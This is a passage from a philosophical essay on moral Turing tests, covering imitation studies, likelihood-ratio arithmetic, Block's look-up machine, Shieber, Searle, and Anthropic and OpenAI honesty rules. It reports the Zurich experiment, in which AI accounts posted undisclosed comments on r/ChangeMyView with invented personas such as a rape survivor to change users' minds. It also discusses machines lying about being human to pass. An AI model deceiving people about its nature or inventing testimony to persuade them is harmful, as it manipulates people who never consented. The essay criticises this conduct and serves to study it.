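But users' silence is weak evidence that they were fooled. The researchers didn't ask anyone whether the author seemed human, and a reader who suspects a machine may scroll past without saying so. The forum's rules also tell users not to accuse each other of using AI. Without knowing how often users wrongly suspected real people, nobody can calculate their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell machines from people.

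The persuasion results are also hard to interpret as a measure of moral argument. A reader thinking about sexual violence has good reason to give weight to testimony from someone who says they survived rape. If that testimony is invented and she changes her mind, this may show only that she believed what a stranger said about their own life. The same problem would arise in an imitation test about ethics if the machine's assigned persona included a bereavement or a sick child.

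The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that it had manipulated people who had never agreed to take part and had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that they had checked every comment by hand before posting it. Their first point has some force, since people read differently when they expect a machine, but it doesn't show that the researchers had to experiment on people who had come to the forum in good faith. OpenAI had already measured persuasion by collecting posts from the same forum and showing the models' replies to separate evaluators. The University of Zurich formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

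### The missing live test

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had judges question a 2025 or 2026 model about ethics alone in a live, blinded conversation. Almost all the evidence on ethics comes from pre-written answers by older models, while the live tests of newer models cover general conversation. Any estimate of how a current model would do in a live moral Turing test has to combine these two kinds of evidence.

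With a good persona prompt, a language model would probably pass a short test with ordinary judges. Garcia and his colleagues lowered judges' accuracy, though not to chance, just by rewriting davinci-002's answers. In a San Diego study, a persona prompt was enough to make judges choose GPT-4.5 over real people as the human. Limiting the conversation to ethics would also exclude the questions that best helped judges identify the machine in the San Diego study.

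Without such a prompt, the machine would be easier to identify, at least for some judges. The experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues recognised unmodified machine prose almost every time, and a careful paragraph about competing duties gives such readers many clues.

The effect of sustained disagreement is harder to predict. People rarely have to defend anything in small talk, but in a conversation about ethics the judge can object to the machine's advice, invent a parallel case and ask why the answer differs, or return after ten minutes to something it conceded at the start. A machine might stand out if it gives way to every objection, or if it answers each one with the same patient fairness. But people also contradict themselves and give way to avoid a quarrel, so judges might not know which behaviour to treat as a clue.

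Researchers could test how much the topic matters with a small change to the San Diego procedure. They would assign half the judges to talk freely and the other half to discuss a single moral case, use the same models, prompts and human partners for both groups, and compare the win rates. To examine disagreement, they could require some judges in the second group to challenge the first piece of advice they receive, whatever it is.

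## What failing the test shows

If judges question a machine about ethics for an hour and nearly all of them identify it, the result is evidence that the machine doesn't talk about ethics as people do. To conclude that it doesn't understand morality, we must also assume that a machine with moral understanding would talk about ethics as people do, and the test provides no evidence for that assumption.

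Allen, Varner and Zinser argued differently. Under their criterion, a machine that passes is a moral agent, but one that fails may or may not be. Similarly, never having won a chess tournament doesn't show that somebody plays badly, since most good players have never won one.

### Five ways to fail

A machine can give itself away by reasoning badly. In the case of the mother with dementia, the judge might add that her mother is lucid today and has asked for the truth. A machine that still advised telling the mother that her husband is at work would have missed an important consideration. A single mistake is weak evidence that the speaker is a machine, since people make mistakes too. Some mistakes are factual rather than moral. A machine that wrongly believed lucid patients forget bad news within minutes might weigh honesty against distress sensibly and still give bad advice.

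A machine can be identified by its style, however good its reasons are. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model could recognise GPT-5's answers from features such as punctuation, which have no bearing on whether an answer makes moral sense. A Polish priest writing in English might be just as easy to pick out among native speakers, but that would be no reason to doubt his moral judgement.

Some machines may stand out because their answers are better than the human ones. A judge who insults her partner for ten minutes and gets patient, useful replies may decide that no person would have put up with her. GPT-4 may be an example, since judges preferred its explanations to the students' and still identified it, although something else may have given it away. Antipov points out that a machine's moral reasoning can also look too ideal, as if it worked in theory but nobody could follow it in ordinary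 life. If a machine's advice to an exhausted daughter is to grieve with her mother for an hour every morning, a judge who thinks "nobody could keep that up" has found a fault in the advice. So a researcher who suspects that a machine failed because its answers were too good has to read them to check whether they were.

A machine may also hold a defensible but unusual moral outlook. If asked about a wasps' nest in the loft, for example, it might count the wasps' suffering as a serious reason against poison. If the machine always does so, one person in fifty does, and half of a judge's partners are machines, then a judge who answers "machine" whenever she hears this view will be right 98% of the time. She will also misjudge every person who holds it, and those people aren't morally incompetent. Bentham was in a small minority when he argued in the eighteenth century that the suffering of animals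 matters morally. Whether such a view is defensible depends on the arguments for it, and a judge can identify the machine without considering them.

Finally, a machine fails if it admits to being one. An organiser can forbid the question "Are you a machine?", but many other questions lead to the same admission. If the judge asks "What did you do when your own father was dying?", an honest machine has to reply that it never had a father. Such questions come up naturally in a conversation about ethics, because people often explain a moral view by describing something that happened to them. An honest reply doesn't show incompetence and, if anything, counts in the machine's favour.

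Of these failures, only the one caused by bad reasoning supports the conclusion that the machine lacks moral competence. The judge gives the same verdict, "machine", in every case, but her explanation may help to identify which kind of failure occurred.

Turing considered a similar objection in 1950. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Nobody would conclude that the man couldn't think. Similarly, a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so lose the imitation game unfairly. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that if somebody can build a machine that plays the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

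In his reply, Turing conceded that a machine could think and still fail his test. This didn't threaten the conclusion he cared about, which concerned machines that do well. Anyone who wants to use a moral Turing test to reject machines, for example as advisers in a care home, can't rely on his reply, because such a policy would wrongly exclude competent machines that fail.

### How far a failure shifts the odds

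A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. For a failed test:

likelihood ratio = P(fail, if incompetent) / P(fail, if competent)

Suppose that 95% of morally incompetent machines fail, and that 80% of competent ones fail because of their style, their honesty or some other harmless difference. The figures in this part of the argument are invented. With these rates, an incompetent machine is about 1.19 times as likely to fail as a competent one (0.95 / 0.80).

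A researcher updates her opinion by multiplying her earlier odds by this ratio. If she thought the machine equally likely to be competent or incompetent, her odds go from even to 1.19 to 1 in favour of incompetence, and her probability that it is incompetent rises from 50% to 54%. If she was already 80% sure that it was incompetent, her probability rises to 83%.

The failure makes so little difference because most machines fail, competent or not. With the same figures, a pass would be better evidence, since 20% of competent machines pass and only 5% of incompetent ones do. That fourfold difference would raise a 50% probability that the machine is competent to 80%. But this result depends heavily on the 5% figure, and a good persona prompt might help many more incompetent machines pass.

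Repeating the test doesn't help much either, because ten failures with the same harmless cause are hardly stronger evidence than one. A machine that writes in long, careful paragraphs will probably do so in all ten conversations, and an honest one will admit what it is each time. If the ten failures were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 5.6.

A researcher can raise the ratio by removing the harmless causes of failure. If she matches the style of the answers and forbids questions about the partner's identity and past, perhaps only 30% of competent machines will still fail, along with 75% of incompetent ones. The ratio is then 2.5, and someone who began with even odds should be 71% confident that a machine that fails is incompetent. Careless design can lower the ratio. If judges may ask outright whether the partner is a machine, and competent machines are more likely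 to tell the truth, perhaps 97% of competent machines will fail, compared with 90% of incompetent ones. Failure would then be very slight evidence of competence.

An evaluator can learn more by reading the transcript than by counting verdicts. Suppose that 30% of incompetent machines give a lucid mother the same advice as a confused one, and that only 3% of competent machines do. Finding this mistake multiplies the odds that the machine is incompetent by ten, whether or not the judge noticed it.

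Measured values would be better than invented ones, but they are hard to get. A researcher would first have to sort a set of machines into competent and incompetent, and if she could do that reliably, she would have little need for the imitation test.

### Lying in order to pass

To pass, a machine has to claim to be human, or at least let the judge believe it is, in a conversation about ethics. If the judge asks whether it would lie to a stranger to win a game, answering "no" would probably help it most, but that answer would itself be a lie told to a stranger to win a game.

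In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz argue that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morals, even if the test is based on actions rather than talk. One of their main objections is that a machine could pass by deceiving the judge. It could also pass despite inadequate reasoning, or while behaving worse than it is able to, since people often behave badly and the machine only has to match them.

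They propose verification instead, which doesn't require the machine to pass for a person. Designers would make the machine's reasoning open to inspection, so that they can account for it and use it to predict reliably how the machine will act. Before a robot handed out medicine on a ward, for example, an engineer would check why it accepts one patient's refusal of a dose, and whether the same process works when the next patient is confused.

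Verification is clearly a better aim than passing as human for a machine in a responsible job. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that it is difficult, and it is even harder with a language model, because an engineer can't read the model's moral principles from the numbers set by training. Verification also requires somebody to decide which reasoning is morally acceptable, a problem that Allen, Varner and Zinser hoped to avoid.

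But a good reply to the charge of deception is that misleading someone in a game isn't lying if everybody knows the rules. A poker player who bluffs isn't dishonest, and neither is the man in Turing's party game who invents a hairstyle. The judge knows that one of her partners may be a machine instructed to mislead her, and she has agreed to play.

Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, supports this reply by distinguishing sincere from performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine claim, in the speaker's own voice, that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know isn't a direct expression of the speaker's views, as when a user asks Claude to play a role or write a persuasive essay. Only sincere assertions can break the honesty rules. The constitution also defines deception as an attempt to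 create false beliefs that the other person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood the situation. A judge who signed up for an imitation test has consented to briefly holding some false beliefs.

The users of r/ChangeMyView had not, so this defence doesn't cover the Zurich experiment.

Even where the defence clears the machine of dishonesty, it makes the machine's words weaker evidence about its morals. If "I'm a nurse from Leeds" isn't a lie because the machine is performing, then "I could never lie to my own mother" may be part of the performance too. The judge can no longer take the machine's moral statements as sincere answers, and a test of moral competence is supposed to examine sincere answers.

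### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Anthropic's rules allow a business that builds a product on Claude to give Claude another name and personality, and to have it avoid confirming which company's model it is. The business may not have Claude "claim to be human when directly and sincerely asked". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar rule that Claude must not deny being an AI to "a user who sincerely wants to know", even when it is playing another AI character.

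It isn't obvious how these rules apply to an imitation test. The judge wants to know whether her partner is a machine, but she has also agreed that the answer may be false. Anthropic lets users ask Claude to lie to them, so a judge who set up the game herself could presumably get a false answer within the rules. In most experiments, however, the researcher writes the instructions and the judge consents on a form that the model never receives. From the conversation alone, the model can't distinguish her from a worried customer who has been told nothing. If it admits to being an AI to be safe, it fails the test because it followed a reasonable rule.

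OpenAI has been more permissive about honesty in general. In its Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) made "Do not lie" a default that explicit instructions could override. In one example, a company wants to hide that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. The approved reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", which conceals the model but not the fact that Fred is a machine. OpenAI added that using a model to mislead others might break its separate usage policies. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, those policies protect users from an AI that denies being one when they sincerely ask.

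The 2025 rules could also expose a model that never said it was a machine. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they required the model to describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but to state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a user asked whether it believed in affirmative action, one approved answer began, "I don't have any opinions on that". Few people would say this about a subject they were willing to discuss, so the answer would be a strong clue that the speaker was a machine. But the answer would reflect company policy, and the model might still be able to weigh the arguments.

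That clue may now be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised the rules around five values. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that honesty and transparency together form one of these values, and that the model can take a side when asked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. He also reports that users can still explicitly override rules at the level where the 2025 version placed "Do not lie", so that default has probably survived in some form.

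Rules of this kind don't determine what a model will do in a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. In San Diego, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did very well when instructed to pass as human, although some judges asked directly whether their partner was a person. Researchers who compare models should therefore report how often each one admitted to being a machine, because a model that admits it could get the same score as one that imitates people badly.

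### Does the comparative version repair the test?

Asking judges which answer is morally better, instead of which came from the machine, removes two of the five ways to fail. The machine no longer fails for saying that it is a machine, and an unusually good answer should help it. Bad reasoning still counts against it if the judges notice.

Style can still affect the result in the comparative version, because judges may take polished prose for good character. An unusual moral outlook, such as concern for wasps, may even do the machine more harm than in a test where judges try to identify it. A judge can mark the machine down simply because she disagrees with it, but she can't identify it by its concern for wasps unless she suspects that machines are more likely than people to care about them.

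According to Antipov, Arnold and Scheutz object that this version still relies on imitation as the criterion of moral behaviour. That seems only partly right, because the machine can win by acting quite unlike a person. But its result still depends on whose behaviour the researcher compares it with. For example, a machine that phones for an ambulance an hour late would beat a man who ignores a neighbour's calls for help.

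The comparative version is also flawed because people may not prefer the better answer. A man might ask whether he must visit his dying brother after ten years of silence. One answer is that he owes his brother nothing and should protect his own peace. The other is that he should go, that it will probably be unpleasant, and that his brother was partly right about the quarrel. If the second answer is correct but 70 of 100 judges choose the first because the second seems harsh, the first wins. A machine that had learned to give people the advice they like would do well on this test, as would a person who did the same.

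Asking for reasons doesn't remove the problem. Antipov observes that a long chain of argument is good evidence of thinking, which is what Turing wanted to test, but doesn't show whether an act is moral. People can argue ingeniously for a cruel act, so a judge who rewards the fuller explanation may choose the worse act. None of the studies that compared GPT-4 or GPT-4o with students or with Appiah measured what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

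Still, failing the comparative version is probably stronger evidence against a machine than being identified in the original, because it has fewer harmless causes. If, to use invented figures again, 60% of incompetent machines and 25% of competent ones failed, the likelihood ratio would be 2.4 instead of 1.19. A developer whose machine failed would still have to read the pairs it lost, because the judges may have rejected its advice either for being callous or for asking more of people than they wanted to give.

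## Imitating an answer and having the capacity behind it

A machine can fail a moral Turing test for many harmless reasons, but it is hard to see how it could talk well about ethics for an hour by accident. Many people therefore take a pass more seriously than a failure. Their argument has two premises:

1. Judges can't tell the machine's answers to moral questions from the answers of people who have moral understanding.
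2. The best explanation of such answers is that whoever gives them has moral understanding.

So the machine probably has moral understanding.

Experiments can establish the first premise, though a result near chance with thirty judges and some careless human participants wouldn't do so. Even if a large, well-run test established it, the argument would still depend on the second premise, which is an inference to the best explanation. Doctors reason this way when they infer measles from a rash and a fever, and they go wrong when they overlook another illness with the same symptoms. The other possible causes of a machine's humanlike answers include a good memory, a large stock of similar texts, and fluency in the way people talk about ethics.

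### What moral understanding is

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, defines moral understanding as understanding why a moral claim is true, and she analyses this as a set of abilities. In the dementia case, let the claim be that the daughter shouldn't tell her mother every morning that her husband is dead. Let the reason be that the mother would grieve each time as if for the first time, and would have forgotten by the next day. Somebody who understands the claim accepts it, accepts that this is the reason, and in suitable circumstances can:

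- follow another person's explanation of why the claim is true
- explain it in her own words
- reach the claim when she knows only the reason
- supply the reason when she knows only the claim
- reach a similar conclusion from a similar reason in a new case, such as that of a man with amnesia who asks every day after his dead brother
- supply the right reason when she knows only the conclusion in the new case.

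Hills contrasts this with knowledge taken on trust from someone else. If a sensible nurse tells the daughter not to repeat the news, the daughter may know that this is right without knowing why, and she will not know what to do when her mother is lucid. Hills takes another example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is sincerely against sexism and can recognise blatant cases, but he is bad at recognising subtler ones that nobody has explained to him. A judge who asked Peter only about blatant cases would think he understood sexism well.

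The abilities on Hills's list are all abilities to explain and infer, so people can exercise every one of them in a typed conversation. Such a conversation is therefore better evidence of moral understanding than of courage or patience. But on her account, the moral claim being explained must also be true, so a machine that fluently defended a cruel conclusion could not understand why that conclusion was right.

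*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills's account as too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. If the criticism is sound, a woman who has sat with a grieving parent may understand something that skill in giving reasons doesn't supply. A machine could then have all six abilities in Hills's account and still lack part of what she understands. The argument that passing the test shows moral understanding is therefore easiest to defend on Hills's definition, although an old counterexample challenges it even there.

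### Block's look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that has no intelligence but gives a sensible reply to anything a judge could type in an hour. Its programmers first list every sequence of sentences that a person could type in that time. They then keep only the sequences that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might use the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

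The machine only has to search this list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is over. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies, such as a clever pun, belongs to its programmers.

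Now suppose Aunt Bertha was a wise old nurse, and the programmers recorded what she would say in every possible conversation about ethics. If the judge says the mother is lucid today and wants the truth, the machine correctly changes its advice, because the programmers wrote that branch of the conversation years ago. It seems to have every ability on Hills's list, including the ability to deal with new cases, even though no case is new to it and it never weighs the mother's distress against her wish to know.

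Nobody could build it. Suppose that a conversation lasts only 200 words and that the speakers use a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of possible strings is:

10,000²⁰⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰⁰ = 10⁸⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even a machine that stored one string on every atom would need 10⁷²⁰ universes. Most of these strings are gibberish that the programmers would leave out, but this doesn't help much. By a common estimate, English carries about five bits per word, which gives about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible strings of 200 words. For an hour's conversation, Block considered a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which he admitted rested on an arbitrary guess about how many sentences make sense.

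Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anybody says. If an unintelligent machine could have that capacity in any conceivable world, the definition is wrong. He also suggested that a simpler machine, combining a small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble.

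He allowed that a machine could be intelligent without working like a human brain. If friendly Martians wrote good philosophy and made good films, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their brains processed information differently. His argument rules out only one very simple way of producing replies. So working differently from a person doesn't by itself show that a language model lacks understanding, though some facts about how it works might.

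People can borrow intelligence in the same way. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so in effect they play each other, and Jones looks like a genius to anyone who hasn't noticed the copying. A man who sent every moral question to his sister and passed on her answers could likewise seem wise.

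*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so Block's conclusion that its inner workings are what count against it doesn't follow. If so, a sufficiently thorough judge could detect that lack. But Block gave the machine a sensible reply to everything a judge could say within the hour, so it is hard to see what she would detect in that time.

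### Shieber's limit on storage

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that anyone running a real test can ignore it. He compares the test to throwing darts at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 randomly thrown darts land on red, then red probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, a machine that responds sensibly in 75% of a random sample of possible conversations could probably do so in more than half of all possible conversations, including those nobody has tried.

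Shieber calculates that if a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it handles at least 75% of a random sample of k conversations is less than e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 140 million for 300. (Shieber gives 1 in 10 billion for 300, but his formula doesn't support that figure.) A large sample therefore makes it very unlikely that a machine will pass by luck, for example by typing good replies at random.

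A machine that looks up its replies in a stored table could sustain only a short conversation. Each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible conversations, so the table soon becomes larger than the universe can hold. Shieber estimated that limit generously by dividing space into the smallest cells that physics recognises, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and assuming that each could store one bit. He arrived at 10¹⁸⁴ bits and rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size could cover conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute.

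The result hardly depends on the physical estimate of storage capacity. More recent theory suggests a limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits, which would reduce the conversation a table could cover to about 80 words. Even if the capacity were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table could cover only about 800 words, which Shieber puts at less than five minutes of conversation.

The same calculation shows that a language model is not a look-up table of the kind Block described. LLaMA-3.1-405B, one of the models in the San Diego tests, consists of about 405 billion numbers, which at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 trillion bits. A look-up table of that size could cover all plausible conversations only up to about 43 characters, or nine words, but the model held five-minute conversations in San Diego.

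A machine can do more than look up replies and still lack moral understanding. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, and leaves open whether another argument against the test succeeds. His answer also assumes that judges may ask anything and that their questions are a random sample of what anyone could ask, but judges who talk about ethics are much more predictable.

Suppose a judge has ten turns and each time says one of 20 things people commonly say at that point. There are then 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible conversations. At 100 bytes each, the final replies would fill about a petabyte, which a large company could easily store. With twenty turns, there are about 10²⁶ possible conversations, and no company could store the replies. So Shieber's argument is strong only when judges talk for a long time or say unexpected things, rather than asking a few standard questions.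 A table with ten entries would have been enough for the ten fixed cases in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues.

Shieber also explains why a transcript may convince the judge but should not convince other people. A judge who knows which topics a machine handles well can keep to them, and the conversation will look just like an honest test. Computer scientists call this a cooked demo. When a company publishes an impressive moral conversation with its chatbot, readers can't tell how many others it discarded. The conversation would be more convincing if outside judges had chosen the questions and the company had published every conversation.

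### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle's objection applies to every program, however compact, so storage limits don't answer it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a locked room while people outside push questions in Chinese under the door. Searle knows no Chinese, but he uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of those he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker.

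Searle says that he would still not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would also only manipulate symbols according to their shape. He concludes that running a program, even one that passes the Turing test, is never enough for understanding. If a woman in Shanghai wrote to the room about her mother's dementia, she might receive kind and sensible advice from a man who didn't know what her letter was about.

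The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese although he doesn't, just as a person can understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that he must understand whatever a system inside him understands, and defenders of the reply reject that assumption.

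Another reply is that the symbols need a connection to the world. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, it might link the character for "rice" to rice. Searle answered that the cameras would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from cameras. The objection that symbols need a connection to the world has some force against language models that learn only from text, but less against those that also process images and sound.

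Other critics asked Searle to imagine a program that simulates every brain cell of a Chinese speaker. He replaced the brain cells with water pipes, which he would open and close according to the rulebook, and said that neither he nor the pipes would understand anything. Some critics also argued that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, so it would be unfair to judge machines differently. Searle thought this missed the point, because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

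These exchanges depend heavily on intuitions about strange cases, and such intuitions are easy to change. Block reports a counterexample from the philosopher William Lycan. If you shrank to the size of a molecule inside somebody's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with an experience. Yet people do have experiences. Shieber goes further and calls Searle's central claim "an article of faith". That seems too dismissive, since Searle's critics haven't shown that the right program would be enough for understanding. But the thought experiment doesn't show that it wouldn't be enough.

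Searle's argument doesn't predict that the room will make a mistake, which matters for interpreting a moral Turing test. If the room's advice changes for the right reasons whenever the facts change, no further question can reveal whether anything in it understands. A daughter who only wants reliable advice can probably ignore this problem, but not if she also wants to know whether her adviser understands what grief is.

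### A pass as evidence

"The Turing Test" in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* distinguishes a behaviourist reading of the test from an inductive one. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive reading, success in the test is evidence about what goes on inside the machine. Block's machine refutes the behaviourist reading because it behaves as if it thinks but doesn't think. It weakens the inductive reading much less, because behaviour can be good evidence of thinking even if a machine could produce the same behaviour without thinking.

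The American philosopher James Moor proposed the inductive reading of the test in 1976 and defended it again in 2001, when he rejected the idea that the test defines thinking. He compared the inference to the one we make about each other. We judge from what a friend says and does, without examining her brain, that she understands why a lie would hurt. We can change our minds if we later discover that she was reading from a script.

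According to Shieber's account of the debate, Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that a machine's success was better explained by its following a program. Moor answered that intelligence was at least as good an explanation. The two explanations may be compatible. A complete account of a nurse's brain cells would explain every word she says, but it wouldn't show that she doesn't understand her patients.

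How a program produces its replies can matter, though. If a machine is looking up replies that Aunt Bertha thought of, that undermines the claim that it understands. A language model calculates which word is likely to come next, but that description leaves open how it does the calculation. To predict the next word of good moral advice, a model might need to represent who would suffer and why, or patterns in the wording might be enough. Shieber doubts that anyone could decide between understanding and a look-up table without assuming the answer. That may be true if the conversation is the only evidence, but the size of the machine and the contents of its training text are evidence too.

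The comparison with friends also leaves out our knowledge that a friend has a brain like ours, has been hurt by lies, and learned about lying by telling some. Her good answers probably have the same causes as our own. A machine has a different structure and history, so the same answers from a machine are weaker evidence of understanding. They are still evidence, and the machine's history can make them stronger. If its developers had removed every discussion of lying from its training text and it still explained what was wrong with a particular lie, that would be more impressive than the same explanation from an adult.

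### People who can talk the talk

People can also pass for something they are not. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. He learned to discuss their work as they did, though he could not have done it himself. He calls this interactional expertise, which means being fluent in the language of a skilled practice without being able to do it.

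In a test that Collins and his colleagues published in 2006, a physicist in the field set seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine specialists then compared the two sets of answers. Seven couldn't say which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist. Nine judges are very few, but the result shows that a man who had never worked as a physicist could convince some specialists that he was one of them.

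Collins's group also ran imitation games about perception. Judges with normal colour vision found it hard to detect colour-blind people who were pretending to see colours normally. People who pretended to have perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, were much easier to detect. Collins explained the difference by how much talk about each ability the pretenders had heard. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by conversation about red doors and green traffic lights, whereas most people rarely hear anyone discuss what perfect pitch is like.

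If he is right, language models should imitate moral talk well. Books, newspapers and online forums are full of arguments about what people owe each other and descriptions of guilt and grief. A machine could learn from these how people talk about guilt without feeling any itself, much as a colour-blind man learns that blood is red.

The gap Collins found between talk and skill matters more for some uses of a machine than for others. Caring for the mother takes patience day after day and a sense of when a joke would help. Hills agrees that acting well is partly practical know-how, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising. Passing a typed test is poor evidence that a robot carer would have that know-how. But an adviser's job is largely talk, so the same pass is better evidence of how well a machine would advise the daughter.

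Collins did understand some physics. He could follow an argument between physicists, explain it and say why one side had a point. But he could not do the mathematics or build the equipment. His success depended on the kind of question he was asked, and a judge who had asked him to derive an equation would probably have caught him.

In 2011 the American economist Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, proposed a different test, which he called an ideological Turing test. He wanted to check a claim by his fellow economist Paul Krugman that liberals could describe conservative views accurately, while conservatives couldn't do the same for liberal ones. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room and pretend to be one of them. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who the impostor was. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

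Caplan's test separates understanding a view from being committed to it. He would like to pass as a liberal, but passing wouldn't make him vote like one. A language model can argue as a strict Kantian in one conversation and as a utilitarian in the next if someone changes its persona prompt. It might persuade philosophers of each school that it was one of them. That would be some evidence that it understood both theories, but it wouldn't show which, if either, would guide its decisions.

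Grasping a view in this way also falls short of what Hills means by moral understanding. A vegetarian who passes as a meat-eater knows why people think it is acceptable to eat meat. On Hills's definition, the vegetarian doesn't understand why it is acceptable, because she doesn't believe that it is. If eating meat is wrong, nobody understands why it is acceptable. So even a perfect imitation of a committed person doesn't show whether the speaker accepts what it says or whether what it says is true.

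Hills also discusses the philosopher Robert Howell, who is interested in people whose moral beliefs have no effect on the rest of their lives. For example, someone may know from a trusted friend that he should give money to the needy, but feel no inclination to do it. Howell thinks such a person lacks the integration of belief, feeling and action that virtue requires. A conversation is a poor way to detect this problem in a person, and probably no better with a machine.

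### What the judges asked and what the machine had read

The San Diego judges mostly made small talk. A machine with no moral understanding could have answered most of their questions just as well, so GPT-4.5's success there is almost no evidence that it has any. A test limited to ethics is better, but judges can still ask questions that are too easy, such as whether one may lie to spare a friend's feelings or steal bread for a hungry child. Thousands of writers have discussed these questions, and a machine can combine their reasons, objections and replies into an answer that ethicists would accept.

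Suppose that a machine with no moral understanding answers every familiar question well but gives itself away on half of the unfamiliar ones. A judge who asks it fifty familiar questions will never catch it, but five unfamiliar questions reduce its chance of going undetected to 1 in 32. Passing the fifty familiar questions leaves the likelihood ratio at 1, even if every machine with moral understanding would pass, while passing the five unfamiliar ones raises it to as much as 32. The number of unfamiliar questions therefore matters far more than the length of the conversation.

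It is harder to say which questions are new. The dilemmas that Meincke's team used were too recent for GPT-4 to have memorised the columnist's replies. But newspapers have printed advice about wills, weddings and difficult neighbours for more than a century, and a dilemma published last week may differ from an old one only in the names. If a model answers a recent dilemma well, the researcher still has to check how closely that dilemma resembles earlier ones.

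The version of GPT-3 that imitated Daniel Dennett is a clear example of a model that learned its answers from similar texts. Dennett had already worked out his views on most of the topics in print, and the model had learned to write more in the same manner. That can explain why experts often mistook its answers for his, without supposing that it had acquired his understanding of the mind. Much of the intelligence that the experts recognised was probably Dennett's, even though the model didn't look up its replies as Block's machine does.

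If a developer has published its training text, a researcher can search it for cases like the ones she plans to use. She can't do this for most commercial models because the companies keep that text secret, but she can still write cases that combine considerations rarely found together. For example, the mother may have recorded a video before her illness asking always to be told the truth. Her son, who pays for the care home, has forbidden the staff to mention his father's death. The mother has lately begun to hold hands with another resident, whom she calls by her husband's name and whose wife visits on Sundays. The judge could ask who should be told what, and then which of these facts matters most and which would make no difference if it changed.

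Learning from texts doesn't disqualify a machine, because people also learn much of their morality from stories, parents and arguments with friends. Hills accepts that children may rely on what others tell them, and she thinks that moral understanding develops through practice. The important question is whether the learner can handle cases that the teachers never discussed. Experiments can test this directly by changing one detail of a case at a time, but a good judge can do some of this in conversation.

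If a machine handled the care home case well, and defended its reasons through an hour of objections while conceding the good ones, memory and borrowed phrases would be poor explanations of its success. Searle's doubt would remain, since he thinks a program could do all this without understanding anything. It would also be unclear whether the machine was committed to what it said. It might reason well about what the daughter owes her mother and still be playing a part, as Caplan would be in a room full of liberals.

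## Tests of moral competence that do not rely on passing as human

Researchers can test whether a machine recognises what matters in a moral case, without disguising it as a person, by changing one detail at a time and seeing which changes alter its answer. These and similar tests have multiplied since 2025, with mixed results. Current models are good at listing the considerations that bear on a dilemma. They are less good at keeping their judgements consistent across cases, and they often describe a consideration correctly but don't act on it.

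### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

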